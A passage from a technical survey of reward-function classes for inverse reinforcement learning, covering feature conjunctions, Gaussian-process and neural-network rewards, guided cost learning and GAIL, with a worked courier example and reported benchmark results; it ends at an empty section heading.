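*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) builds the conjunctions with a regression tree, which sorts states into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions and gives each group one value. As Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli explain in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the method alternates between optimisation and fitting. The optimisation step looks for a reward that is consistent with the demonstrations and close to what the current features can express. The fitting step then fits a tree to that reward, splitting any group that was too coarse, and the tree's groups become the features for the next round.

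For the courier, the method might start with all states in one group. The courier walks round grass when carrying a parcel, so the optimisation step has to lower the reward for some states where the courier is on grass with a parcel. A tree fitted to these rewards can split first on grass and then on carrying, which creates the missing feature "grass and carrying".

Levine and colleagues tested the tree method on a simulated highway with many irrelevant features. When the expert was a driver who avoided speeding in the right lane, the tree method predicted the wrong action 22.9 percent of the time, compared with 27.0 percent for maximum-margin planning and 38.6 percent for Abbeel and Ng's loop. The average speeds differed much more. The expert averaged 2.41 and the tree method 2.31, while the two linear methods slowed almost to the minimum speed of 1. A boosted version of maximum-margin planning,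 started from a relevant speed feature, matched the expert's average speed exactly but sometimes sped in the right lane.

A tree puts each state in exactly one group, so a reward with several independent parts needs a group for every combination of them. Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let conjunctions of simple features overlap and put a prior on how many there are. Their prior, the Indian buffet process, goes through the simple features in order. It puts the first in a random number of conjunctions, with mean $\alpha$. It adds the $m$-th to each existing conjunction with probability equal to the number of features already in that conjunction divided by $m$, then starts a random number of new conjunctions with it, with mean $\alpha/m$. With 20 simple features and $\alpha = 1$, the expected number of conjunctions is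 $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1{20} \approx 3.6$, but there is no upper limit. A second part of the prior favours using few of the simple features.

The algorithm then samples from the posterior by repeatedly proposing to add or remove a simple feature, negate one, or change a weight. For each proposal, it runs a planner with the new reward and accepts or rejects the change according to how well a Boltzmann-rational expert with that reward would explain the demonstrations.

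One of Choi and Kim's tests used "objectworld", a 32 by 32 grid scattered with coloured objects. A cell near an object of colour 1 is good if it is also near colour 2 and bad if it isn't, and the other colours don't matter. Their method found four features, while the tree method built 21. Two of the four were exactly the right conjunctions. The other two included an irrelevant third colour, and one of these had a substantial weight of −7.3, so a sparse prior doesn't exclude every feature that fits the data by coincidence.

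They also predicted the routes of ten San Francisco taxis over 500 trips.

| Method | Turns predicted | Route distance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
| Maximum entropy, simple features | 80.3% | 42.8% |
| Bayesian IRL, simple features | 85.0% | 46.9% |
| Bayesian IRL, learned conjunctions | 86.3% | 48.7% |

The fairest estimate of what the conjunctions add is the difference between the last two rows, which use the same model of the expert, and that difference is less than two points. Some of the learned features are still informative. For example, one penalises most turns on a highway but exempts soft right turns, which drivers use to reach exit ramps.

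*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) objects that these methods reach only a limited set of non-linear rewards. Enough conjunctions can express any reward on yes-or-no features, but a reward that varies smoothly with ten distances could need an enormous number. For continuous control, *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) keeps rewards compact by automatically selecting relevant state features.

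### A Gaussian process over rewards

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, dropped the explicit list of conjunctions. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. A kernel gives the covariance between the values at two points. Here the points are feature vectors and the values are rewards, and the basic kernel is

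$$k(x,x') = v\,\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_i \lambda_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2\Big).$$

The number $v$ sets how widely rewards vary, and each feature has its own relevance weight $\lambda_i$. States that differ only in feature $i$ must have the same reward if $\lambda_i$ is zero, but their rewards can differ freely if it is large. The prior therefore favours rewards that change smoothly with the features, and the algorithm learns from the demonstrations which features matter.

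Ordinary Gaussian-process regression needs observed outputs, but an IRL algorithm never sees a reward. Levine and colleagues treat the rewards at a chosen set of feature vectors, called inducing points, as unknowns. Let $u$ be the vector of these rewards, $K_{uu}$ the matrix of kernel values between inducing points, and $K_{su}$ the matrix of kernel values between all states and the inducing points. The reward at every state is then the process's best guess given $u$,

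$$r = K_{su}K_{uu}^{-1}u,$$

and the algorithm chooses $u$, $v$ and the relevance weights together to maximise

$$\log P(D\mid r)\;-\;\tfrac12\,u^\top K_{uu}^{-1}u\;-\;\tfrac12\log|K_{uu}|\;+\;\log P(v,\lambda),$$

leaving out a constant. The first term is the probability that a soft-optimal expert with reward $r$ would produce the demonstrations $D$. The second penalises rewards that vary in ways the kernel makes unlikely. The third penalises flexible kernels, and the last is a prior on the kernel's own parameters.

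Without that last prior, the best-scoring reward would again be zero everywhere, which explains nothing. If all the relevance weights shrink to zero, the inducing points become indistinguishable, the determinant $|K_{uu}|$ goes to zero, and the third term goes to plus infinity. The other terms stay finite if $u$ shrinks to zero as well. Levine and colleagues prevent this by adding a little noise to the positions of the inducing points and penalising kernels that make any two of them redundant. Another penalty, $\sum_i\log(\lambda_i+1)$, keeps most relevance weights small.

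### The courier's conjunction in a kernel

Suppose there are four inducing points, one for each combination of road or grass with or without a parcel, and $v = 1$. The true reward is −3 for grass with a parcel and 0 for the other three combinations. The features are one for grass and one for carrying a parcel, with no feature for their product.

With both relevance weights at 1, the second term of the objective is −11.3 and the third is +0.9. With both at 4, the terms are −4.7 and almost zero. Ignoring the prior on the kernel, the larger weights score higher by nearly 6 units of log probability, because they let the reward for "grass with a parcel" differ more from the rewards for neighbouring cases. If the penalty on grass were only 0.5, the smaller weights would score higher, and the kernel would smooth the reward across the four cases. So the class becomes more flexible only when the reward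 needed to explain the behaviour is irregular enough to justify it.

If "carrying" and "morning" always coincide, the kernel can't distinguish them, and neither can a long list of features. The distance between any two recorded states then depends only on the sum of the two relevance weights, and the sparsity penalty favours putting the whole sum on one of them. According to Bobu (2022), this kind of confusion arises because people give demonstrations to teach a robot about the reward, not about the features. This is a reason to ask people about features directly.

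### What the Gaussian process costs and achieves

Each optimisation step solves the soft planning problem for the current reward and inverts $K_{uu}$, which takes on the order of $n^3$ operations for $n$ inducing points. On a 32 by 32 grid, the inversion takes about a billion operations with an inducing point at every state and about a million with 100 points. Levine and colleagues use the states visited in the demonstrations, plus some random ones, as inducing points. The reward class therefore grows with the data, since each newly visited state adds an inducing point. The objective is generally not convex, so the method can stop at a poor local optimum, unlike the linear maximum-entropy method. Levine and colleagues restart the optimisation from several random positions, which matters most for a modified kernel they use when the reward is flat in some regions and changes abruptly in others.

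"Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes" tested its method on objectworld, a grid with objects in two colours, using eight-step demonstrations from a soft-optimal expert. Performance was measured by how much true return an agent loses by planning with the learned reward. With 16 or more demonstrations, the Gaussian process reward consistently performed as well as the true reward, both on the original grid and on four new grids with the objects moved. Sixteen demonstrations contain only 128 steps, while the grid has 1,024 states. Linear maximum entropy improved with more data but levelled off at a worse result, because no weighting of the supplied features gives the right reward. With 32 demonstrations and up to 12 colours, most of them irrelevant, the Gaussian process still performed well.

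On the highway, the expert drove fast except within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. With discrete features, the Gaussian process did only modestly better than earlier methods on the training road, but much better on new roads. The linear methods had found rewards that gave reasonable behaviour for the wrong reasons, much like the courier's four-weight reward. The pattern also held when people gave the demonstrations.

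These tests favour the method in two ways. First, Levine and colleagues chose rewards that are hard for linear methods, and they expect linear maximum entropy to do about as well when good features are already known. Second, the simulated expert followed the soft-optimal model that the Gaussian process assumes. The tree method assumes an optimal expert, so it built an overcomplicated reward to fit the expert's random mistakes. When Choi and Kim reran objectworld, their conjunctions performed about as well as the Gaussian process with a fully optimal expert, and better with an expert that acted at random a fifth of the time.

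### Searching with fewer planning runs

Planning for each candidate reward takes a lot of computation, and researchers have found two different ways to reduce it. *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) also uses a Gaussian process, but to predict how well each reward fits the demonstrations. The designer supplies a reward formula with a few parameters $\theta$. After each planning run, the algorithm updates the predicted fit for every $\theta$ and next tries the parameters with the largest expected improvement.

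Ordinary kernels work poorly here because they assume that nearby parameters fit about equally well and distant ones needn't. In IRL, two distant parameter vectors can produce identical behaviour. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore compare rewards through a projection. For a demonstration $\tau$, they sample random paths $\tau'$ with the same start and length, write $R_\theta(\tau)$ for the discounted reward of a path, and compute

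$$\rho_\tau(\theta) = \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}+\sum_{\tau'}e^{R_\theta(\tau')}}.$$

This requires no planning. With several demonstrations, the projection is a list of such numbers, and the kernel measures the distance between lists.

Potential-based shaping doesn't change the projection in the limit of long paths. If the shaping term at each step is $\gamma\phi(s')-\phi(s)$, the discounted terms along a path of length $L$ sum to $\gamma^L\phi(s_L)-\phi(s_0)$. All the paths share the same start, so $\phi(s_0)$ cancels from the ratio, and the other term vanishes as the paths get longer. Doubling every reward does change the projection. If a demonstration scores −2 and a single random path scores −4, the projection is 0.88, and after doubling it is 0.98. An optimal expert would behave identically in both cases, but a soft-optimal one wouldn't, and the projection maps two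 rewards to the same point only if they give paths the same probabilities.

The table gives the share of runs that reached the expert's return and the average number of rounds they took.

| Environment | Projected kernel | Ordinary kernel | Bayesian IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid | 70%, 16 rounds | 50%, 30 rounds | 80%, 631 rounds |
| Börlange road network | 100%, 2 rounds | 80%, 10 rounds | 80%, 98 rounds |
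| Point-mass maze | 80%, 51 rounds | 20%, 28 rounds | not applicable |

The savings are large, but the reward classes tested are very small. The grid's reward has three parameters, and Balakrishnan and colleagues leave higher-dimensional classes to future work. In a robot-reaching task, they also found that the result got worse as the search continued. The reward found by round 11 gave reward only when the gripper was close to the target. By round 90 the search had found one that fitted the demonstrations better but rewarded the gripper anywhere in a large sphere, and the robot's success rate fell. Searching efficiently does not prevent this failure when the class contains a wrong reward that fits the demonstrations better than the right one.

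Metelli and colleagues avoid planning altogether, and the designer doesn't supply reward features either. Their method first fits a policy $\pi_\theta$ with $k$ parameters to the demonstrations. If that policy is the best of its kind, a small change in its parameters can't improve the return to first order, so

$$\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a) = 0,$$

where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and following the policy afterwards. These are $k$ linear equations in the unknown values $Q^\pi$. Standard linear algebra gives a basis for all the solutions, and subtracting the policy's average value in each state turns them into reward features.

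The courier problem has 200 states and four moves, so $Q^\pi$ has 800 entries. A policy with six parameters leaves at least 794 dimensions of $Q^\pi$ undetermined. The most flexible policy has 600 free parameters and still leaves 200 dimensions undetermined, one per state, which is the same ambiguity found earlier by counting unknowns. The designer now has to choose a policy model instead of reward features. A flexible model narrows down the reward more but can overfit the demonstrations. A simple model is less likely to overfit but leaves more possible rewards.

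Because the equations are linear, the negative of any solution is also a solution, so the equations can't distinguish the best policy from the worst. Metelli and colleagues therefore add a second-order rule. They look for the reward of a fixed, nonzero size under which the return falls most steeply as the policy moves away from the expert's. The exact version is too slow for most problems, so they use an approximation with a closed-form solution.

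In a simulated taxi problem with 100 demonstrations, an agent learned faster from the recovered reward than from the true one. The true reward arrives mainly at the end of a trip, while the recovered reward is based on how each action compares with the expert's average in that state. However, the recovered reward covers only the state-action pairs that the expert visited, so Metelli and colleagues suggest a large penalty for all others. With that penalty, a robot that learned its reward from a courier would avoid a new lawn just because the courier had never crossed it.

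### Learning the prior from other tasks

A company with a hundred couriers can learn from the first ninety-nine what the hundredth probably wants. Multi-task and meta-IRL methods do this by learning a shared prior or a shared representation. With a prior that has parameters $\eta$, and demonstrations $D_i$ from each task $i$, the training problem is

$$\max_\eta\;\sum_i \log\int P(D_i\mid r)\,P(r\mid\eta)\,dr.$$

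For a new task, the algorithm keeps $\eta$ fixed and updates the prior with the new demonstrations.

Suppose that across couriers, the weight on grass with a parcel has mean −4 and standard deviation 1, and that an estimate of one courier's weight from a single demonstration has a standard error of 3. Combining the prior with one demonstration gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.95. Without the prior, the same precision takes ten demonstrations.

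Now suppose the new courier rides a mountain bike and likes grass, with a weight of +2. With the prior, the estimate is −3.4 after one typical demonstration and takes 18 demonstrations to reach zero. Without the prior, a single demonstration gives the right sign about three times in four. The prior does harm here because the earlier couriers agreed so closely.

A shared representation has the same weakness. If the training tasks never distinguished wet grass from dry, a compact representation may not preserve the difference. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train one network to compress demonstrations into a short description of the task and another to turn that description and a state into a reward. Their training data include the true rewards, unlike the data used in most meta-IRL. They prove that with enough data the learned reward approaches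 the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probability given the demonstrations. Planning for that average maximises expected return, since a policy's return is linear in the reward. But the proof assumes that the training data come from the true distribution of tasks and behaviour, and the cyclist example violates that assumption.

In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, Choi and Kim use a Dirichlet process mixture, which sorts demonstrations into groups, each with its own reward, and can add a new group when no existing one fits. The cyclist may therefore be put in a separate group, but a new group at first gets little of the benefit that the shared prior was meant to provide. *Basis for Intentions* instead uses an agent's own earlier reinforcement-learning experience to speed up inference.

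### Hyperbolic distance as a reward

Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the number of parameters as low as in a linear model and change the geometry instead. The learned parameters $\theta$ mark a point in feature space, and a state's reward is $-\frac12 d^2$, where $d$ is its distance from that point. In ordinary flat space, this is a sum of separate contributions from the features. In hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from a centre, the distance at curvature −1 is

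$$d = \operatorname{arcosh}\Big(\sqrt{1+\|\phi\|^2}\,\sqrt{1+\|\theta\|^2}-\phi\cdot\theta\Big).$$

The first square root mixes all the features $\phi$, so the effect of one depends on the others.

Rusu and colleagues tested the idea on visitors to a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. The features were the distances to 13 exhibits and the visitor's position. They trained the models on 18 recorded walks, tuned them on 4 and predicted the other 4. The hyperbolic reward, with 15 parameters, gave the smallest errors both along the route and at its end, ahead of a neural network with 1,601 parameters. Four test walks are very few, and they didn't compare the hyperbolic reward with the Gaussian process, either here or in their objectworld tests.

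They also measured how strongly each pair of exhibits interacted in the learned reward and compared this with how often visitors who approached one exhibit closely also approached the other. The correlation was 0.52 for the best hyperbolic model, 0.21 for the neural network, and close to zero for the linear model. The neural network is a more meaningful comparison than the linear model, because a linear reward has no interactions by construction.

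The interactions come from the formula, and the data can't adjust them independently. If the courier's designer codes grass and carrying as 0 or 1, only one $\theta$ gives the three harmless combinations equal rewards at curvature −1, and it gives grass with a parcel a bonus of about 0.11 instead of a penalty. Coding "empty-handed" as 1 instead of "carrying" turns the bonus into a penalty. The designer would have to know the direction of the interaction before choosing the code, whereas the Gaussian process can learn an interaction in either direction from the same two features.

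## Neural-network rewards held in check by regularisation

The Gaussian process's kernel assumes that states with similar features have similar rewards. That assumption fails on Binaryworld, a test problem from *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Each cell of its grid is red or blue, and a state's nine features are the colours of its own cell and the eight around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise, so recolouring one cell can turn a reward into a penalty. Conjunctions of features also work poorly, because 126 colour patterns have exactly four blue cells and another 126 have exactly five.

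A neural network only has to count. If $n$ is the number of blue cells, the reward

$$r = \max(0,n-3) - 3\max(0,n-4) + 3\max(0,n-5) - \max(0,n-6)$$

equals 1 at four, −1 at five and 0 at every other count. Each term is the output of one rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero. Four units are enough because all of them use the same count.

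A large enough network can approximate almost any reward, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right features. But this class of rewards is far too large for the data alone to determine the right one. A penalty on the reward, the network's architecture, or the training procedure has to limit the effective size of the class.

### Passing the visitation error back through the network

Deep maximum-entropy IRL keeps Ziebart and colleagues' objective and replaces the weighted sum with a network $r_\theta$. Write $d_E(s)$ and $d_\theta(s)$ for how often the expert and the learner's current policy visit state $s$. The gradient of the log-likelihood is

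$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta} = \sum_s \big(d_E(s) - d_\theta(s)\big)\,\frac{\partial r_\theta(s)}{\partial\theta}.$$

The bracketed term is the effect of changing the reward at one state, and the last factor is the effect of the network's weights on that reward. For a linear reward, the last factor is the feature vector, and the formula becomes the linear method's difference in feature expectations.

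Each round of training computes a reward for every state, solves the soft planning problem for those rewards, and works out how often the resulting policy visits each state. It then subtracts these visit frequencies from the expert's and passes the differences back through the network by backpropagation, the standard way of finding how each weight contributed to an error. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, pulls them towards zero.

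Suppose the learner steps on one patch of grass while carrying a parcel 0.3 times per trip on average, and the courier never does. The error there is −0.3. If the reward were a table with a separate entry for each state, this error would lower only the entry for that patch. In a network, it changes weights that all states share, so the reward for carrying a parcel over other patches of grass tends to fall too. However, the network makes the objective non-convex, and every round still requires planning.

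On Binaryworld, with demonstrators who took random actions 30 percent of the time, the network recovered the reward accurately. The Gaussian process gave wrong rewards for colour patterns it hadn't seen. On Objectworld, where the reward suits a smooth kernel better, the network's extra flexibility meant it needed more demonstrations than the Gaussian process to do well. The network also overfitted slightly more when the experimenters added irrelevant colours.

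The comparison is less favourable on real routes. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) fitted several reward classes to trips in nine metropolitan areas and counted how often the best route under each reward exactly matched the driver's. The parameter counts are for the worldwide versions.

| Reward class | Parameters | Driving routes matched |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | not applicable | 42.7% |
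| Linear | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| One entry per link in the road graph | 360 million | 49.3% |
| Network plus link entries | 360 million | 50.3% |

The network gained less than a point over linear weights. Most of the improvement came from essentially the courier's free table, with a penalty like Ng and Russell's on the total size of the entries. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, though the gate was never closed. The model learned a large positive correction for that road. A penalised table can evidently work very well with enough trips, but this correction repairs a mistake in the map, so we can't learn anything from it about what drivers like or about gates in other cities.

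### Guided cost learning

A road network has a known map and a fast planner. A robot arm pouring almonds has neither, so nobody can compute the sum over all paths, $Z$, that the maximum-entropy likelihood requires. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate it from trial runs. If $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the total reward of a path and $q(\tau)$ is the probability density with which the robot produces it, then $M$ runs give

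$$Z(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\exp\big(R_\theta(\tau_j)\big)}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

Dividing by $q$ corrects for the robot producing some paths more often than others. The gradient then raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers that of the sampled paths, mostly those with the largest terms in the sum.

The estimate is most accurate when $q$ is proportional to $\exp(R_\theta)$, but $R_\theta$ is still being learned, so Finn and colleagues alternate between updating the reward and updating the policy. In each round, they run the robot a few times with its current policy, update the reward network using all runs so far, and move the policy a limited step towards higher reward under the updated network. This avoids solving a full planning problem for each candidate reward.

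When $Z$ is estimated from sampled paths and none of them resembles the demonstrations, a flexible network can raise the reward of the demonstrations without limit while barely changing the estimate. With small batches, the objective often became unbounded until Finn and colleagues added the demonstrations to the sampled paths.

They also found that penalising the size of the weights often wasn't enough, since different weights can have very different effects on the reward. They penalised the behaviour of the reward along a path instead. Writing $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$ (they use costs, which are negative rewards), the two penalties are

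$$g_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_t \big[(r_{t+1}-r_t)-(r_t-r_{t-1})\big]^2, \qquad g_{\text{progress}} = \sum_t \big[\max(0,\; r_{t-1}-r_t-1)\big]^2.$$

The smoothness penalty applies to demonstrations and sampled paths, and discourages sudden changes in the slope of the reward. The progress penalty applies only to demonstrations and discourages drops in reward of more than 1 between steps, on the grounds that a robot reaching for a target usually gets steadily closer. In simulation, the smoothness penalty helped in all four settings, and without it the arm never got a peg into its hole. The progress penalty helped in three of the settings.

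Like a feature list, these penalties are assumptions about the task. Suppose the courier's reward is −3 on a single grass cell and 0 on the road before and after it. The smoothness penalty for that path is 54. A reward that falls by 1 per step to −3 and climbs back at the same rate has a penalty of 6, but it gives the courier negative reward for walking on the road near grass. Finn and colleagues acknowledge that sharp changes are sometimes right, though slow-changing rewards were adequate in all their experiments.

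Finn and colleagues tested the method on a PR2 research robot, using 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. In one task, the robot had to get almonds into a target cup. It got 84.7 percent of them in with a network reward and none with a simpler reward that was quadratic in its raw measurements. An earlier method that didn't adapt its sampling got only 10 percent in with the same kind of network, so the larger reward class was necessary but not sufficient. Finn and colleagues also tried to learn rewards directly from image pixels, but found the problem too underdetermined.

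Those successes came from policies trained alongside the reward for each new position of the cup. When the robot learned the reward once and then planned with it for new positions, the success rate fell from 84.7 to 34 percent. On an easier task, placing a plate in a rack, the reused reward worked every time. Finn and colleagues conclude that the rewards for harder tasks explain the demonstrations only locally, and suggest keeping the policy and discarding the reward. That is reasonable when the goal is to get the task done, but a reward that holds only locally is a serious weakness when the goal is to learn what the demonstrator was trying to do.

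### The regulariser determines what the learner matches

Even a reward that the user later discards affects the policy. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, worked out exactly how. Let $\psi(r)$ be a convex penalty on rewards, infinite for any reward that the class excludes. Regularised maximum-entropy IRL solves

$$\min_r \Big\{\psi(r) + \max_\pi\Big[\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a) + H(\pi)\Big] - \sum_{s,a} d_E(s,a)\,r(s,a)\Big\},$$

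where $d_E$ is now the expert's occupancy measure and $H(\pi)$ is the policy's discounted entropy. Ho and Ermon prove that planning for the resulting reward, with the same entropy bonus, gives the policy that minimises

$$\Delta_\psi(\pi) - H(\pi), \qquad \Delta_\psi(\pi) = \max_r\Big\{\sum_{s,a}\big(d_E(s,a)-d_\pi(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a) - \psi(r)\Big\}.$$

The quantity $\Delta_\psi$ is the maximum, over all rewards, of the expert's expected return minus the learner's, minus the penalty on that reward. The proof rewrites the problem in terms of occupancy measures. In that form, the problem is convex in the reward and concave in the learner's behaviour, so swapping the order of the minimum and maximum doesn't change the answer.

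Suppose there is no penalty and every reward is allowed. If the learner takes some action in some state less often than the expert, a reward of 1,000 there and zero elsewhere gives the expert a lead of 1,000 times the difference. Larger rewards increase this lead without limit, so the learner has to reproduce the expert's occupancy measure exactly, with $d_\pi = d_E$ everywhere, to keep the maximum lead finite.

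If the only allowed rewards are weighted sums of features with $\|w\|_2 \le 1$, with no further penalty, the expert's largest lead over the learner is $\|\mu_E - \mu(\pi)\|_2$, the distance that Abbeel and Ng's loop reduces. The learner matches the expert's feature expectations, and any other difference in behaviour has no effect on the lead under any allowed reward. This is why the four-weight courier could carry every parcel over wet grass and still pass.

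The entropy term restricts the policy rather than the reward. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replaces it with other strongly convex penalties on the policy, which also prevent constant rewards from explaining the expert's behaviour.

Exact matching is a problem because the learner has only a sample of the expert's behaviour. Suppose the courier has two equally good routes and picks one at random each morning. There is a one in eight chance that four recorded trips all use the same route, and a policy that matches them exactly would never take the other. Ten trips of 30 steps can cover at most 300 of the courier's 800 state-action pairs, so exact matching rules out at least 500 pairs only because they weren't recorded. In a random environment, there may be no policy that reproduces the recorded frequencies, in which case the unregularised problem has no solution.

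### GAIL's compromise

Ho and Ermon's method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), uses a penalty that depends on the demonstrations. It allows any reward that is positive everywhere, and sets

$$\psi_{\text{GA}}(r) = \sum_{s,a} d_E(s,a)\,\big[r(s,a) - \log\big(1-e^{-r(s,a)}\big)\big].$$

Inserting this in $\Delta_\psi$ cancels the term $\sum d_E\, r$, which was the source of the unlimited lead. With $D = e^{-r}$, a number between 0 and 1, what remains is

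$$\max_D \Big\{\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\log D(s,a) + \sum_{s,a} d_E(s,a)\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

This is the objective for training a classifier, usually called the discriminator, to estimate the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner rather than the expert. GAIL alternates between improving the discriminator and updating the policy to increase the reward, $-\log D$.

The expression's maximum equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, apart from a constant. If we scale each measure to sum to 1, the divergence is 0 for identical behaviour and about 1.39 for behaviour with no overlap. A learner that spends 5 percent of its time on state–action pairs missing from the demonstrations, and otherwise matches them, has a divergence of about 0.035. Exact matching would forbid this deviation. GAIL therefore tolerates small departures from the sample,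 as a linear class does, but can still detect any kind of difference.

However, the divergence is smallest when the learner copies the sample perfectly, so the penalty alone doesn't stop overfitting. The resulting reward also isn't very informative, because when the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere. The reward is then $\log 2$ everywhere, and every policy is optimal under a constant reward. Adversarial IRL (AIRL) changes the discriminator to recover a reward that transfers to other environments.

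GAIL did well as an imitation method when Ho and Ermon compared it with two linear methods and direct copying on nine simulated control tasks. On a humanoid robot, it matched the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried, while copying never got above 60 percent of the expert's performance. On a four-legged "ant", the linear methods did worse than choosing actions at random. But on classic small problems such as balancing a pole, the linear methods were mostly close to the expert, and copying beat GAIL on a simple reaching task.

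Some of GAIL's success in the original experiments may be due to its restriction to positive rewards. In several walking tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls, so a reward that is always positive favours staying upright, whatever the demonstrations contain. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) found that GAIL's reward did much better than the alternatives on tasks with variable episode lengths, but that the advantage disappeared once the learner treated the end of an episode as a state with its own learned reward.

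Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents while varying over 50 design choices, including how to regularise the discriminator. Explicit regularisation made little or no difference on the four easiest tasks but helped on harder ones. Spectral normalisation, which limits how quickly the network's output can change with its input, was the best method overall. Weight decay was only slightly worse, as was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. A very low learning rate for the discriminator, at least a hundred times lower than the policy's, seemed to act as a regulariser when no other was used.

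Discriminators trained on human demonstrations worked better with stronger regularisation, fewer hidden units and lower learning rates than those trained on demonstrations from artificial agents. All three settings limit the class of reward functions, and how much to limit it depends on who gave the demonstrations. Only two tasks had usable human data, so the finding is tentative, but it matters because most tests of these methods use artificial experts.

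### A guarantee for very wide networks

None of this shows that training will find the best reward in the class. For linear rewards, convexity settled that question. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, prove a similar result for networks with one very wide hidden layer,

$$r_\theta(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m b_j \max(0,\theta_j\cdot x),$$

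where $x$ is a vector of length 1 that describes the state and action. The signs $b_j$ are random and fixed, and training changes only the weights $\theta_j$, which also start at random. A second network of the same form estimates the soft values $Q_{\text{soft}}$.

Their algorithm has a single loop. In each round it

1. improves the value network with one small update from a sampled transition,
2. sets the policy proportional to the exponential of the estimated values,
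3. samples one expert trajectory and one learner trajectory, and
4. moves the reward weights to raise the reward of the expert's trajectory relative to the learner's.

The step sizes are meant to let the policy converge faster than the reward changes, hence "two-timescale", so that the policy stays close to the best one for the current reward. This removes the need to solve a planning problem in every round. Zhang and colleagues show that the algorithm needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-8}$ steps to come within $\varepsilon$ of a global optimum, up to an additional error that shrinks as the network gets wider. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore takes up to 256 times as many steps.

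The proof assumes that the state distribution under any policy converges at a geometric rate, that the sampled inputs don't concentrate in a few directions, and that each soft value update brings any two different estimates closer together. It also assumes finitely many actions and a network width that tends to infinity.

The "global optimum" here is the reward that best fits the demonstrations already collected. The $\varepsilon^{-8}$ refers to computation steps, which can all reuse the same few demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues add a corollary about the number of demonstrations, but it isn't a credible measure of how many a rich class needs. The required number falls with the square of the width. At $m = 1{,}000$, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, with 95 percent confidence, it is about 0.3 of a demonstration. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for a reward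 fixed in advance, to a reward that the algorithm picks after seeing the data. A valid bound has to cover every reward the algorithm might have picked, typically using covering numbers.

In the experiments, a learner given a single demonstration scored 5,075 on a simulated running robot, compared with 5,098 for the expert and 3,255 for GAIL. On the simulated ant, it scored 4,920 and the expert scored 5,926. These are good results, but they support the single-loop approach more than the theorem, because the reward networks had layers of only 64 units, the actions were continuous, and a different algorithm trained the policy.

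### What a network can express near its starting point

In a very wide network, each weight has to move only slightly to change the output, so for a given input, almost every ReLU stays in the on or off state it had at the start of training. If this pattern doesn't change at all, the reward is linear in $\theta$. Its features are copies of the input, each multiplied by zero or by a fixed constant according to the random starting weights, so training can't learn new features. Zhang and colleagues use this approximation to show that their objective is nearly concave in the reward weights, so a point with no uphill direction is close to globally optimal.

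In other words, they recover the guarantee for linear rewards by working where the network is almost linear in a huge number of randomly chosen features. Such a network doesn't learn features, so it lacks the advantage described at the start of this section, that a network can build a useful intermediate quantity, such as the number of blue cells, and reuse it.

*On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) proves that random features can't learn even a single ReLU with normally distributed inputs unless the number of features or the size of their weights grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ordinary gradient-based training can learn the same ReLU. Zhang and colleagues use input vectors of length 1 instead, but in high dimensions normally distributed vectors all have nearly the same length, so the difficulty probably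 remains.

The limitation won't affect every reward. Yehudai and Shamir also show that random features can learn low-degree polynomials, such as the courier's "grass and carrying", which is a product of two features. A penalty that applies only when a weighted combination of a hundred sensor readings crosses a threshold is much closer to their hard case. To learn it with a network of practical size, training has to move the weights far enough to create new features, and the near-linear argument for a global optimum no longer holds when the weights move that far.

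## Rewards written as programs or formal task descriptions

A nearly linear network struggles with a penalty that switches on at a threshold, but a programmer can write such a penalty in one line. The courier's rule fits on one line too. Leaving out the known reward for a delivery, it is

`return -3 * grass * carrying`

where `grass` and `carrying` are each 0 or 1. This suggests taking the reward class to be every program in some language. The class is vast, because a program can have any length, but its members have a natural order from short to long. A learner that prefers short programs needs a lot of evidence before it returns a long one.

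### What a short program costs

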